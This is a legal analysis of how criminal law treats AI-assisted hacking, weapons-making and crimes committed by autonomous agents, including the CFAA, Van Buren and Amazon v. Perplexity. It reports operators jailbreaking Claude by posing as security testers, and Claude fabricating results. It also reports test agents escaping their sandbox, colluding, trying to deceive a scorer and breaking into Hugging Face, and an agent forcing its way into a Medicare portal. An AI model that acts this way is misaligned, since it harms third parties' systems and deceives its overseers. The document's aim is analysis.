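| Subsection | Conduct | State of mind | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Obtaining defence or foreign-policy secrets, then passing them on or keeping them | Knowing access, wilful disclosure or retention | 10 years |
| (a)(2) | Obtaining information by unauthorised access | Intentional access | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
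| (a)(3) | Entering a non-public federal government computer | Intentional access | 1 year |
| (a)(4) | Obtaining something of value by access that furthers a fraud | Knowledge and intent to defraud | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending code or commands that cause damage | Knowing transmission, intentional damage | 10 years for listed harms, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(B) | Causing damage by unauthorised access | Intentional access, reckless damage | 5 years for listed harms, otherwise 1 |
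| (a)(5)(C) | Causing damage and loss by unauthorised access | Intentional access only | 1 year |
| (a)(6) | Trafficking in passwords | Knowledge and intent to defraud | 1 year |
| (a)(7) | Extortion by threats to computers or data | Intent to extort | 5 years |

Subsection (a)(2) is the basic hacking offence. The intruder must intend to enter without permission and obtain some information, though reading it on a screen is enough. The maximum sentence rises to five years if the intruder acted for profit or to further another crime or civil wrong, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

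Subsection (a)(4) also requires intent to defraud. Someone who uses an AI agent to enter a company's email system and change the bank details on an invoice commits this offence once the money arrives. They also commit wire fraud, which carries four times the maximum sentence, so the prosecutor loses little if the hacking charge fails.

The three damage offences differ mainly in state of mind, which matters for AI because an agent may do things its operator did not plan. Suppose a man sends an agent to copy a hospital's records, and the agent crashes the server that holds them. If he wanted the crash, he faces up to ten years. If he knew the agent might crash the server and sent it anyway, he faces up to five. If the risk never occurred to him, he faces up to one year, because subsection (a)(5)(C) requires intent only for the break-in.

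The five- and ten-year maximums apply only to certain harms, including losses of at least $5,000 in a year, interference with medical care and damage to ten or more computers. Intentional damage can bring 20 years in prison if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury, and life if he causes a death. The Act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying files is not damage in itself.

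The password offence is weak because it carries a maximum of one year in prison and requires intent to defraud. Prosecutors can often instead use section 1029, which covers "access devices" such as card numbers and account codes and carries up to ten years for many kinds of trafficking.

The extortion offence would apply to the man who used Claude Code against 17 organisations. It covers threats to expose data obtained by hacking, so each of his ransom notes could bring him up to five years in prison, compared with two under the general law on threats to reputation. Attempting or conspiring to commit any of these offences carries the same maximum sentence as committing it.

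### What "authorisation" means

Most of these offences depend on whether the defendant had authorisation, a word that Congress did not define. The Supreme Court dealt with part of the problem in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money from an acquaintance to look up a number plate in a police database. His job gave him access to it, but only for police work. The government argued that by searching the database for a private purpose he had "exceeded authorized access", which the Act treats much like having no authorisation.

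The Supreme Court rejected, by six votes to three, a reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that would have made criminals of the millions of people who break their employers' computer policies. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a person violates the Act by entering a part of the computer that is off limits to him, but not by obtaining information for an improper purpose if he may obtain it for other purposes. Justice Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or an area within it (quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*). Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* describes the decision as a firm rejection of the reading that the Justice Department had pressed for years.

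Suppose a salesman has a password for his firm's customer database and tells an AI agent to copy all of it for a rival. Under *Van Buren*, he has probably not violated the CFAA, though he may have stolen trade secrets. If he also tells the agent to get into the payroll folder, which his password does not open, and it succeeds, he has violated the CFAA.

The Court left open what counts as a gate, and Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes that the opinion does not explain how a wrongdoer must get round one. A password is clearly a gate, but a ban on AI agents in a website's terms of service may not be. A technical block that detects agents and denies them access falls somewhere in between.

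### The espionage campaign of 2025

This uncertainty would not help someone who sends an AI agent to break into a stranger's network. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes intrusions the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

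Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude's one to four hours of work needed two to ten minutes of human attention.

To convict one of these operators under subsection (a)(2), a prosecutor would first have to show that the operator accessed a computer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in August 2026 that an AI assistant is a tool and that the person using it gains access. That holding would defeat an operator's argument that only Claude accessed the computer, as would the rule on wilfully causing a crime.

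The operators did only a small share of the work, but their intent would not be hard to prove because they made the most important decisions. An operator who picks a company and then approves the attack on it intends the attack. Evidence also suggests that these operators knew they had no permission. Claude is trained to resist requests to attack other people's computers, so they told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. A real tester has a client who has agreed to the test, so someone who invents a client presumably knows that he has no such agreement.

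The operators obtained information from the targets they entered. Their failures would count as attempts if the group had taken a substantial step, and actually attacking a network surely is one. Claude sometimes fabricated results or reported working credentials it did not have. Trying a useless password on a real target can still be an attempt, but an agent may report a break-in that never happened, so a careful prosecutor would check its report against the victim's records.

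The maximum prison sentence would probably be five years for each victim, because the stolen information was presumably worth more than $5,000. It would be ten years if the group had obtained American defence secrets and passed them on. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is a separate crime, economic espionage, with a maximum of 15 years. These penalties have little effect unless someone can arrest the operators, and China does not hand over its own citizens.

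Future operators may give their agents less precise orders. If someone asks an agent to learn all it can about a rival, without mentioning hacking, and the agent breaks into the rival's systems, that person did not obviously intend the break-in. The case is closer to an intrusion that no human ordered.

The group might also have hacked Anthropic, in the legal sense, by deceiving Claude. *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes* (Fiorinelli and Zucca, 2025) suggests that "jailbreaking", or getting round a model's restrictions, might fall under laws against unauthorised access in some countries. In the United States this seems doubtful after *Van Buren* if the user has a valid account. He is allowed to send the model messages, and a refusal that he can talk his way past is not much like a locked folder. Using a stolen account key is a clearer violation, and Microsoft has sued people who allegedly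 used such keys to resell access to its AI models.

### Convictions

It is hard to count the people convicted of hacking with AI because the use of AI is not an element of the offence. Prosecutors don't need to mention it, so it is probably missing from many court records.

The best-known conviction comes from Japan. Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki with no background in computing, asked several chatbots for pieces of code and combined them into a program that could lock a victim's files and demand a ransom. He told police he had hoped to make easy money. Police reported no victims. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years, so he goes to prison only if he offends again in that time.

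Japanese police have also arrested several teenagers accused of hacking with ChatGPT's help. In February 2025 they announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16. The boys had allegedly bought stolen passwords, used a program written with ChatGPT's help to log in to a mobile phone company's systems, then opened phone lines in other people's names and sold them. In December 2025 police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka on suspicion of using ChatGPT in an attack that exposed the records of about seven million customers of an internet café chain. Japan's family courts deal with most offenders under 20, and they sit in private, so these cases may never produce a public sentence.

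### Making and selling hacking tools

Hayashi was guilty before he attacked anyone, because Japan's Penal Code makes it a crime to create a malicious program for use on other people's computers without good reason. An American prosecutor would have had more trouble, because the CFAA doesn't make it a crime to create malware, and its only provision on tools covers passwords. Another federal statute, section 2512, covers devices designed mainly for secretly intercepting communications, including some spyware. For other malware, the prosecutor would have to prove an attempt, and a finished program with no chosen victim might not count as a substantial step towards hacking anyone.

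People who sell hacking tools are easier to convict than people who only make them, because sellers can be charged with aiding their customers' crimes. Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas programmer, sold NanoCore, a program that let its users secretly control other people's computers. He pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, and in 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison. Prosecutors could show that he had advertised the program on a hacking forum and knew that many of his buyers planned to use it illegally.

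Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an article, including a program or data, intending someone to use it for hacking. It is also a crime to supply one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way, or to obtain one for use in hacking. Hayashi would have been guilty under this section if he had made his program in London. The maximum sentence is only two years, whereas an American accomplice faces the same maximum as the hacker he helped.

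The belief test is broader than the test in the UK's law on tools for fraud, which requires knowledge or intention. Read literally, it might cover anyone who supplies security software and expects some buyers to misuse it. Guidance reduces this risk by telling British prosecutors to consider whether the maker developed the article mainly for crime, whether it is on sale through legitimate channels and how widely people use it for lawful work.

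The main treaty on the subject is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Article 6 requires countries to punish people who make, sell or distribute programs "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking, if they intend someone to use them for that purpose. Countries may opt out of most of the article, but not its ban on selling passwords. The gap in American law is at least partly deliberate, because when the United States joined, it opted out of the requirement for tools that damage data or disrupt systems, which include most ransomware.

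Article 11 of the newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, published by the Council of the European Union (2025), similarly covers making, selling, obtaining and possessing hacking programs. It has the same requirement of intent and exempts tools for the authorised testing or protection of a system. A country can again opt out, except from the ban on selling and distributing passwords. According to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*, the convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The United States did not sign it at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, and even ratifying it would change little if the government opted out again.

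None of these laws fits general-purpose AI well. A criminal who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), tunes it to write malware and sells it on a forum has arguably adapted a program primarily for hacking. A company that sells a programming agent to millions of engineers has not done so, even if some of its customers are spies. The espionage group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools for security testing, which almost certainly would not meet the treaties' test, though the software it wrote to connect those tools to Claude might.

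Fiorinelli and Zucca make a related complaint that neither the European Union's cybercrime legislation nor its AI Act directly addresses the criminal misuse of generative AI. No provision makes such misuse a crime by name, but a 2013 EU directive already requires member states to punish people who intentionally make or sell programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking, whether or not the programs contain AI. EU law lacks a rule for tools with mainly lawful uses, and an offence broad enough to cover those tools would also cover many innocent suppliers.

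### Amazon v. Perplexity

An AI agent may also have its user's permission to enter a website but not the site owner's. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser, Comet, with a built-in assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits so that Amazon could identify and block them. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon later found a way to block Comet and Perplexity released an update to get round the block.

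Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows both civil suits by victims and criminal prosecution. The same wording defines the violation in both kinds of case, so a ruling in a dispute between two companies can change what counts as a crime.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that in the first ruling, on 9 March 2026, a district court found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not the users had. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Power Ventures had its users' permission to enter their Facebook accounts, but the Ninth Circuit held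 that it broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Judge Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered an appeal.

Stockopedia reported that the three appeal judges grappled at the June hearing with how to apply a 1986 law to AI. They ruled for Perplexity on 4 August. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that the assistant, "however advanced", is "a tool, not a person". They concluded that the user, working through his own computer, had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not. They therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon's warning or its technical block had made access unauthorised.

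They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an agent.

The ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary order and rests on the evidence then before the court. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open other claims against Perplexity and noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service with users. Courts in other parts of the country do not have to follow the decision.

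It could also leave companies that run agents unsure of their legal position. Eric Goldman, a law professor, argues in comments published with McCarthy's article that it invites courts to examine how much a company does to help its users' agents. A company that does enough may count as the one gaining access, but nobody knows how much is enough. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, complained of similar uncertainty when it supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

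The court turned Amazon down on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and that it accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court by telling the judges something that its own servers contradicted. If Perplexity's computers do more of the assistant's work than the judges believed, the question of who gained access may come up again.

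Real intruders gain very little from the decision. An agent that logs in with a stolen password has no permission from the account's owner or from the site, and the Act punishes the person who sent it. Shoppers seem fairly safe from prosecution, since they use their own passwords on accounts they are entitled to open, and after *Van Buren* a breach of a website's terms is unlikely to be a crime by itself.

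### Good-faith security research

Security researchers look for flaws in other people's systems so that the owners can fix them, and their methods can be the same as a criminal's. The simplest protection is the owner's permission, and many companies invite researchers to test their products and pay rewards for the flaws they find. Without an invitation, a researcher who gets past a login has accessed a computer without authorisation, and the CFAA contains no exception for good motives. *Van Buren* helps only those who break the rules of a system they are already allowed to use.

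Security researchers therefore depend on a charging policy that the Justice Department revised in May 2022. Under the policy, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the defendant intended to do good-faith security research and did so. The defendant must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it does not qualify, even if they claim to be a researcher.

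The requirement to avoid harm is harder to meet with AI agents. A researcher testing one website by hand can stop when something looks wrong, but one who has an agent test a thousand overnight must set its limits beforehand. If the agent deletes a customer's records, a prosecutor will want to know what those limits were. The policy depends on how the researcher designed the work, so a researcher whose agent misbehaves should still be safe from federal charges if the design was careful, but may not be if it was careless.

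The policy does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' hacking laws, and it does not stop companies from suing. The department can also withdraw it without Congress's approval. Portugal gave researchers firmer protection in December 2025 by adding an exemption to its cybercrime law for people who look for security flaws in the public interest, report them promptly and do not seek to profit beyond their normal pay.

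## Which laws already cover making weapons with the help of AI?

American federal law already punishes people who make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or bombs, whether or not AI helped them. Prosecutors can bring charges before an attack, and even before there is a working weapon. But a person who only asks a chatbot how to make a weapon, and gets an answer, has usually not yet committed a federal crime.

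### The offences

Most of the offences in the table are in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the main collection of federal crimes. Section 5861 is in the tax code because Congress first controlled the weapons it covers by taxing them.

| Federal law | Conduct | State of mind | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 175(a) | Developing, making, acquiring or possessing a germ or toxin as a weapon | Knowledge, and a purpose of use as a weapon | Life |
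| Section 175(b) | Possessing a germ or toxin of a type or amount that no peaceful purpose justifies | Knowledge | 10 years |
| Section 229 | Developing, making, acquiring, possessing or using a chemical weapon | Knowledge | Any number of years; life or death if someone dies |
| Section 831 | Possessing or using nuclear material without authority, where serious harm results or is likely | Intent | 20 years; life if the offender knowingly causes a death |
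| Section 2332a | Using a weapon of mass destruction, or threatening, attempting or conspiring to | Intent, for an attempt | Life; death if someone dies |
| Section 842(p) | Teaching or sharing how to make a bomb or weapon of mass destruction | Intent or knowledge that someone will use it for violence | 20 years |
| Section 844(d) | Receiving explosives across a state or national border | Intent or knowledge that someone will use them to cause harm | 10 years; more if someone is hurt |
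| Section 5861 | Making or possessing an unregistered bomb, machine gun or silencer | Knowledge of what the object is | 10 years |

Congress created the biological weapons offence in the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*, which states that it is not meant to restrict peaceful research. Under section 175(a) of the U.S. Code, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant had a germ or toxin "for use as a weapon", so a microbiologist who keeps the same germ for research is not guilty. If that purpose is too hard to prove, the prosecutor can bring a lesser charge under section 175(b), which requires showing only that the defendant knowingly had a germ or toxin that no protective, research or other peaceful purpose could reasonably explain. A separate law sets a minimum sentence of 25 years for anyone who knowingly makes or possesses the smallpox virus without the government's authority,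 whatever the reason.

The chemical weapons offence, Section 229 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to assist "in any way, any person", which is broader than the biological weapons offence in Section 175(a). That section mentions helping "a foreign state or any organization", so prosecuting someone for helping a lone poisoner requires the general law on accomplices. The chemical weapons law also allows the attorney general to sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, on the lower civil standard of proof, which is unusual for a weapons law.

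Section 229, read literally, would cover many minor poisonings. But in *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a woman who had spread chemicals on the door handle and car of her husband's lover, who suffered a slight burn. The Court did not believe Congress had meant a law about chemical warfare to cover a local assault. Someone who uses AI to plan a mass poisoning is much closer to what Congress had in mind.

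Section 831 of the U.S. Code chapter *Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles* (2022) concerns nuclear material, so a person who has a weapon design but no plutonium or uranium has not violated it. However, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon violates the Atomic Energy Act, which carries a minimum sentence of 25 years.

The term "weapon of mass destruction" is misleading, because in section 2332a it includes ordinary bombs and grenades. Prosecutors used the section against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber, whose bombs killed three people. The section mostly excludes guns. Federal law generally lets people make an ordinary pistol for their own use if they may lawfully own one, with or without a chatbot's advice, but a person who turns a rifle into an unregistered machine gun faces up to ten years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for such weapons.

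### What treaties require

Other countries have similar laws, partly because treaties oblige them to. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires members to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on their territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes further and requires members to pass criminal laws. A third treaty, on the physical protection of nuclear material, led Congress to pass the original version of section 831 in 1982.

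These treaties bind only the states that join them, but UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member. It requires states to adopt and enforce laws that forbid terrorists and other private groups or individuals to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and funders. The resolution sets no minimum sentences and does not cover conventional bombs, the weapons people have most often tried to make with a chatbot's help.

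### One case in four stages

Suppose a man with no scientific training wants to poison his former colleagues with a toxin. He asks a chatbot how the toxin affects the body and how people have produced it. Neither he nor a medical student who asks the same questions has committed a crime.

If a chatbot user adds that he wants to kill his colleagues, his message is strong evidence of intent, but federal law does not punish intent without an act. The message is probably not a criminal threat either. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a person can be convicted of making a threat only if he was at least reckless about whether others would find it threatening, and someone typing alone to a chatbot may not expect anyone else to read it. He has not committed solicitation either, because that requires urging another person to commit a violent crime, and a chatbot is not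 a person.

A man might have a motive and a target, and get instructions from a chatbot that at first refused to help, by pretending to be a novelist. He would still probably not be guilty of an attempt. An attempt requires a substantial step, which must go beyond preparation and strongly confirm that the person means to go through with the crime. Talk seldom meets that test. In *United States v. Gladish* (2008), a federal appeals court reversed the conviction of a man who had discussed sex online with a police officer posing as a 14-year-old girl, because he had made no real arrangements to meet her. The court reasoned that people say many things online that they will never do. This is presumably even more common in conversations with a chatbot.

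He would be closer to an attempt if he visited his old workplace to find out when it was busiest, because many courts accept that reconnaissance can be a substantial step.

He would also be in more legal danger if he had planned the attack with a friend, because agreeing to make a biological weapon is a conspiracy, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The general conspiracy statute requires a further act beyond the agreement, but Section 175 does not mention one. In *United States v. Shabani* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a drug law with the same omission required no such act. Two friends who seriously agree on the plan may therefore be guilty before they buy anything, while a man who makes the same plan with a chatbot is not.

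Next he orders supplies. Each item may be legal to buy, and the order alone is weak evidence of what he intends. Combined with the conversations, though, it is probably enough to convict him of attempting to develop or produce a toxin as a weapon. The prosecutor would look for a false name or an invented business, check whether he has a hobby or job that might explain the purchases, and compare his shopping list with the chatbot's plan. Jason Siesser, a Missouri man, tried to buy a deadly chemical on the dark web in 2018, using a child's name for the order. He received 12 years in prison for attempting to acquire a chemical weapon.

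An arrest at this point depends heavily on evidence of intent. Without the conversations, the police might have only the man's glassware as evidence. The conversations expose him to a charge of attempt, which under section 175(a) carries the same maximum sentence as the completed crime.

Finally he starts production. Developing a toxin for use as a weapon is enough for the completed offence, so he can be guilty without having a finished product or a way to deliver it. Once he has some of the toxin, prosecutors can also use section 175(b), which matters if he says he was only curious and never meant what he typed.

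Chatbots make mistakes, so the defendant's mixture may be harmless. He could not then be convicted of possessing a toxin, but he could still be convicted of attempt, since courts generally judge an attempt by the facts as the defendant believed them to be. Getting scared and throwing everything away would probably not protect him either, because most federal courts that have considered the question do not accept a change of heart as a defence once a person has taken a substantial step towards the crime.

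For bombs, section 2332a covers attempts to use a weapon of mass destruction but not attempts to develop one, so a prosecutor has to connect the bomb-maker's work to a planned attack. Other laws cover some of this preparation. Section 842 of the U.S. Code forbids most people to receive explosives without a licence or permit, even for a harmless purpose, and section 844 sets a maximum sentence of ten years in prison for doing so. Possessing a finished but unregistered bomb is itself a crime. But someone who collects only ordinary household products may not break any of these laws until he starts to put them together.

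### Free speech and section 842(p)

The early stages are lawful partly because of the substantial step rule and partly because the First Amendment, which protects free speech, has no general exception for dangerous facts. Chemistry textbooks, military manuals and histories of terrorism all contain information that a killer could use. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information as well as to publish it, so a chatbot's user can claim some protection even if the chatbot has no speech rights.

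Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment it exists. The government reads this to include information that a private person works out, so a chatbot that put together an accurate design from public sources might also produce an official secret. In 1979 the government used the Act to persuade a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

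For other weapons, the main restriction on teaching is section 842(p), which has a maximum sentence of 20 years. It prohibits teaching or distributing information on making or using a bomb or weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence. It also prohibits giving the information to a particular person while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

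Section 842(p) was proposed after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, but Congress did not pass it until 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes how worries about the First Amendment helped to delay it over three Congresses. In a 1997 report to Congress, the Department of Justice examined how far the laws on conspiracy, solicitation and accomplices already applied to people who publish bomb-making instructions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department found that terrorist "cookbooks" were readily available, on the internet and elsewhere, and its report strengthened the case for a new law. Section 842(p) is defensible because it requires intent or knowledge, so it does not cover a publisher who merely knows that some unidentified reader might be dangerous.

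Prosecutors have rarely used it. Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website with bomb-making instructions, pleaded guilty and received a year in prison in 2003. Rodney Coronado, an animal rights activist, explained at a public talk how he had made a fire bomb. The jury deadlocked in 2007, and he then pleaded guilty and received a year and a day. Jarrett Smith, a soldier in Kansas who shared instructions online, including with an undercover FBI agent, received 30 months in 2020.

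Section 842(p) deters human experts from advising a bomber, but it has no such effect on a chatbot because it applies only to a "person". If a user writes that he is going to bomb a courthouse and asks for instructions, a chemist who provides them is guilty, since he knows what the user intends. A chatbot that gives the same answer is not, even though the information is equally useful and the user's intention equally clear. The user is not guilty under section 842(p) for receiving the answer, so unless an employee of the developer knew about the conversation, there may be nobody to charge.

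People can still violate section 842(p) with AI. A user who forwards a chatbot's instructions to a friend, knowing the friend plans an attack, is as guilty as if he had written them. The law may also apply to someone who tunes an open-weight model to teach bomb-making and offers it to an extremist group, hoping its members will use it. He would be distributing information "by any means", and the intent version of the offence does not require him to know who will use it. A defence lawyer would argue that a model is a program, not information about bombs. No court seems to have decided this question.

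### Suspects who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven people. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said its model had given information already available online, along with warnings. If he had lived, prosecutors could have charged him with damaging commercial property with an explosive, which carries 7 to 40 years in prison when somebody is hurt. They would not have needed his ChatGPT conversations to prove he did it, though they might have needed them to show how long he had planned it.

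On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus's car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing him and injuring four other people. According to federal investigators, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The following month, prosecutors charged Daniel Park, of Washington state, with providing material support to terrorists, accusing him of sending Bartkus large amounts of a chemical used to make bombs. As charged, the crime carried a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. Park died in custody three weeks after his arrest, before the case went to trial.

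Park was charged in the Palm Springs case because he allegedly supplied Bartkus with a chemical, knowing what it was for. The ordinary law on helping terrorists fitted that conduct well. The charge did not depend on the chatbot that also helped Bartkus, which could not itself be a defendant.

*"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, an October 2026 analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counted at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In one of the latest, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the planning. *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?*, a November 2026 Talker News report, described a police raid on the home of a "doomsday prepper" that led to the evacuation of 80 properties.

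A count of plots does not show how many would have failed without AI, and Livelsberger could presumably have used a search engine instead. But the chatbots' safeguards are unreliable. ICCT cites a test by Tech Against Terrorism, which works with technology companies against extremism, in which about a third of 27 models gave helpful answers to terrorism-related requests. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in planning a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators had no criminal intent, but even someone actually planning a bombing would probably not have committed a federal crime by having the same conversations and doing nothing else.

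### Proposals for new laws

The bills with the most industry support would do little to change that. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed the Scale Biology Act, the Web of Biological Data Act and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, which it expects to help stop AI from increasing the threat of biological weapons. Reuters, in *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026), reports that the company also backs a part of the FRONTIER Act that would require leading AI companies to have independent evaluators assess the safety of their models. These measures appear to deal with data and testing rather than make it a crime to seek such weapons.

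Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced another bill in early 2026, which applies when our poisoner is ordering supplies. It would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. Screening could stop a buyer before anyone can prove what they intend, but it would not stop someone who didn't need DNA.

A new offence for users would have to cover asking or planning, because the later stages are already crimes. Britain already has an offence that applies this early. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant planned an attack, but a defendant with a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, is not guilty. Someone in London who gets a chatbot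 to produce bomb-making instructions may be guilty as soon as he reads them.

Courts would probably strike down an American version under the First Amendment. It would also burden the wrong people, because novelists, worried parents and safety researchers ask chatbots about weapons far more often than terrorists do, and some would stop asking if they had to explain themselves to a prosecutor. Supporters could answer that a biological attack might kill so many people that the police need to be able to act early, not just punish the attacker afterwards.

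Congress could instead punish any preparation for a mass killing if the person intends to carry it out. Another British law, section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, does this for terrorism. It doesn't require a substantial step, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. An intent requirement would protect the novelist and make the law easier to defend in an American court, but intent would be hard to prove. If a suspect has done nothing except talk to a chatbot, the jury has only his words from which to decide whether he meant to kill people or was a lonely teenager with a violent fantasy. The police would also have to learn of the conversation in time to act on it, and at that stage usually only the suspect and the company that runs the chatbot have a record of it. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, there may be no such company.

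## Who is guilty when an AI agent breaks the law without being told to?

Under current American law, probably nobody is guilty unless a human intended the crime, knew about it or deliberately avoided finding out. Hacking and fraud require a guilty state of mind, and a court cannot convict an AI agent because it is not a legal person. Since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, state officials, senators and a legal advocacy group have pursued OpenAI, but federal prosecutors have not announced any charges.

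### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had no reason to attack Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit security flaws. Each agent had to attack a practice target and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had got in. OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world.

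METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to study what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, though METR's president later told the Senate it was about 10,000. Some of the tasks were impossible because no attack on the intended flaw could work. Agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way in five days.

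Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking anything. As METR understands it, that would have been enough to pass. But the agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. OpenAI had not built such a check. The agents began looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected, and so on 11 July this work grew into an attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack wound down the next day, when many of the agents' runs ended.

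METR's figures are estimates. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR says were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed its tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations without anyone noticing. Meta and Google made similar disclosures.

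Agents have also broken in while doing work that had nothing to do with hacking. In June 2026 OpenAI researchers had an agent look into public medical spending. It ran into blocks that kept it from some of the information, and it responded by gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government Medicare portal, according to Patrick (2026), in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?*

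### The legal response

The FBI had not announced an investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create such models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", as quoted in ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). He added that it would be wrong to punish people who lawfully made something that a criminal then took and changed. That does not quite describe the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running its own agents and no criminal had taken them. But the company would still be safe under Patel's test, since there is no sign that it built the agents to commit crimes.

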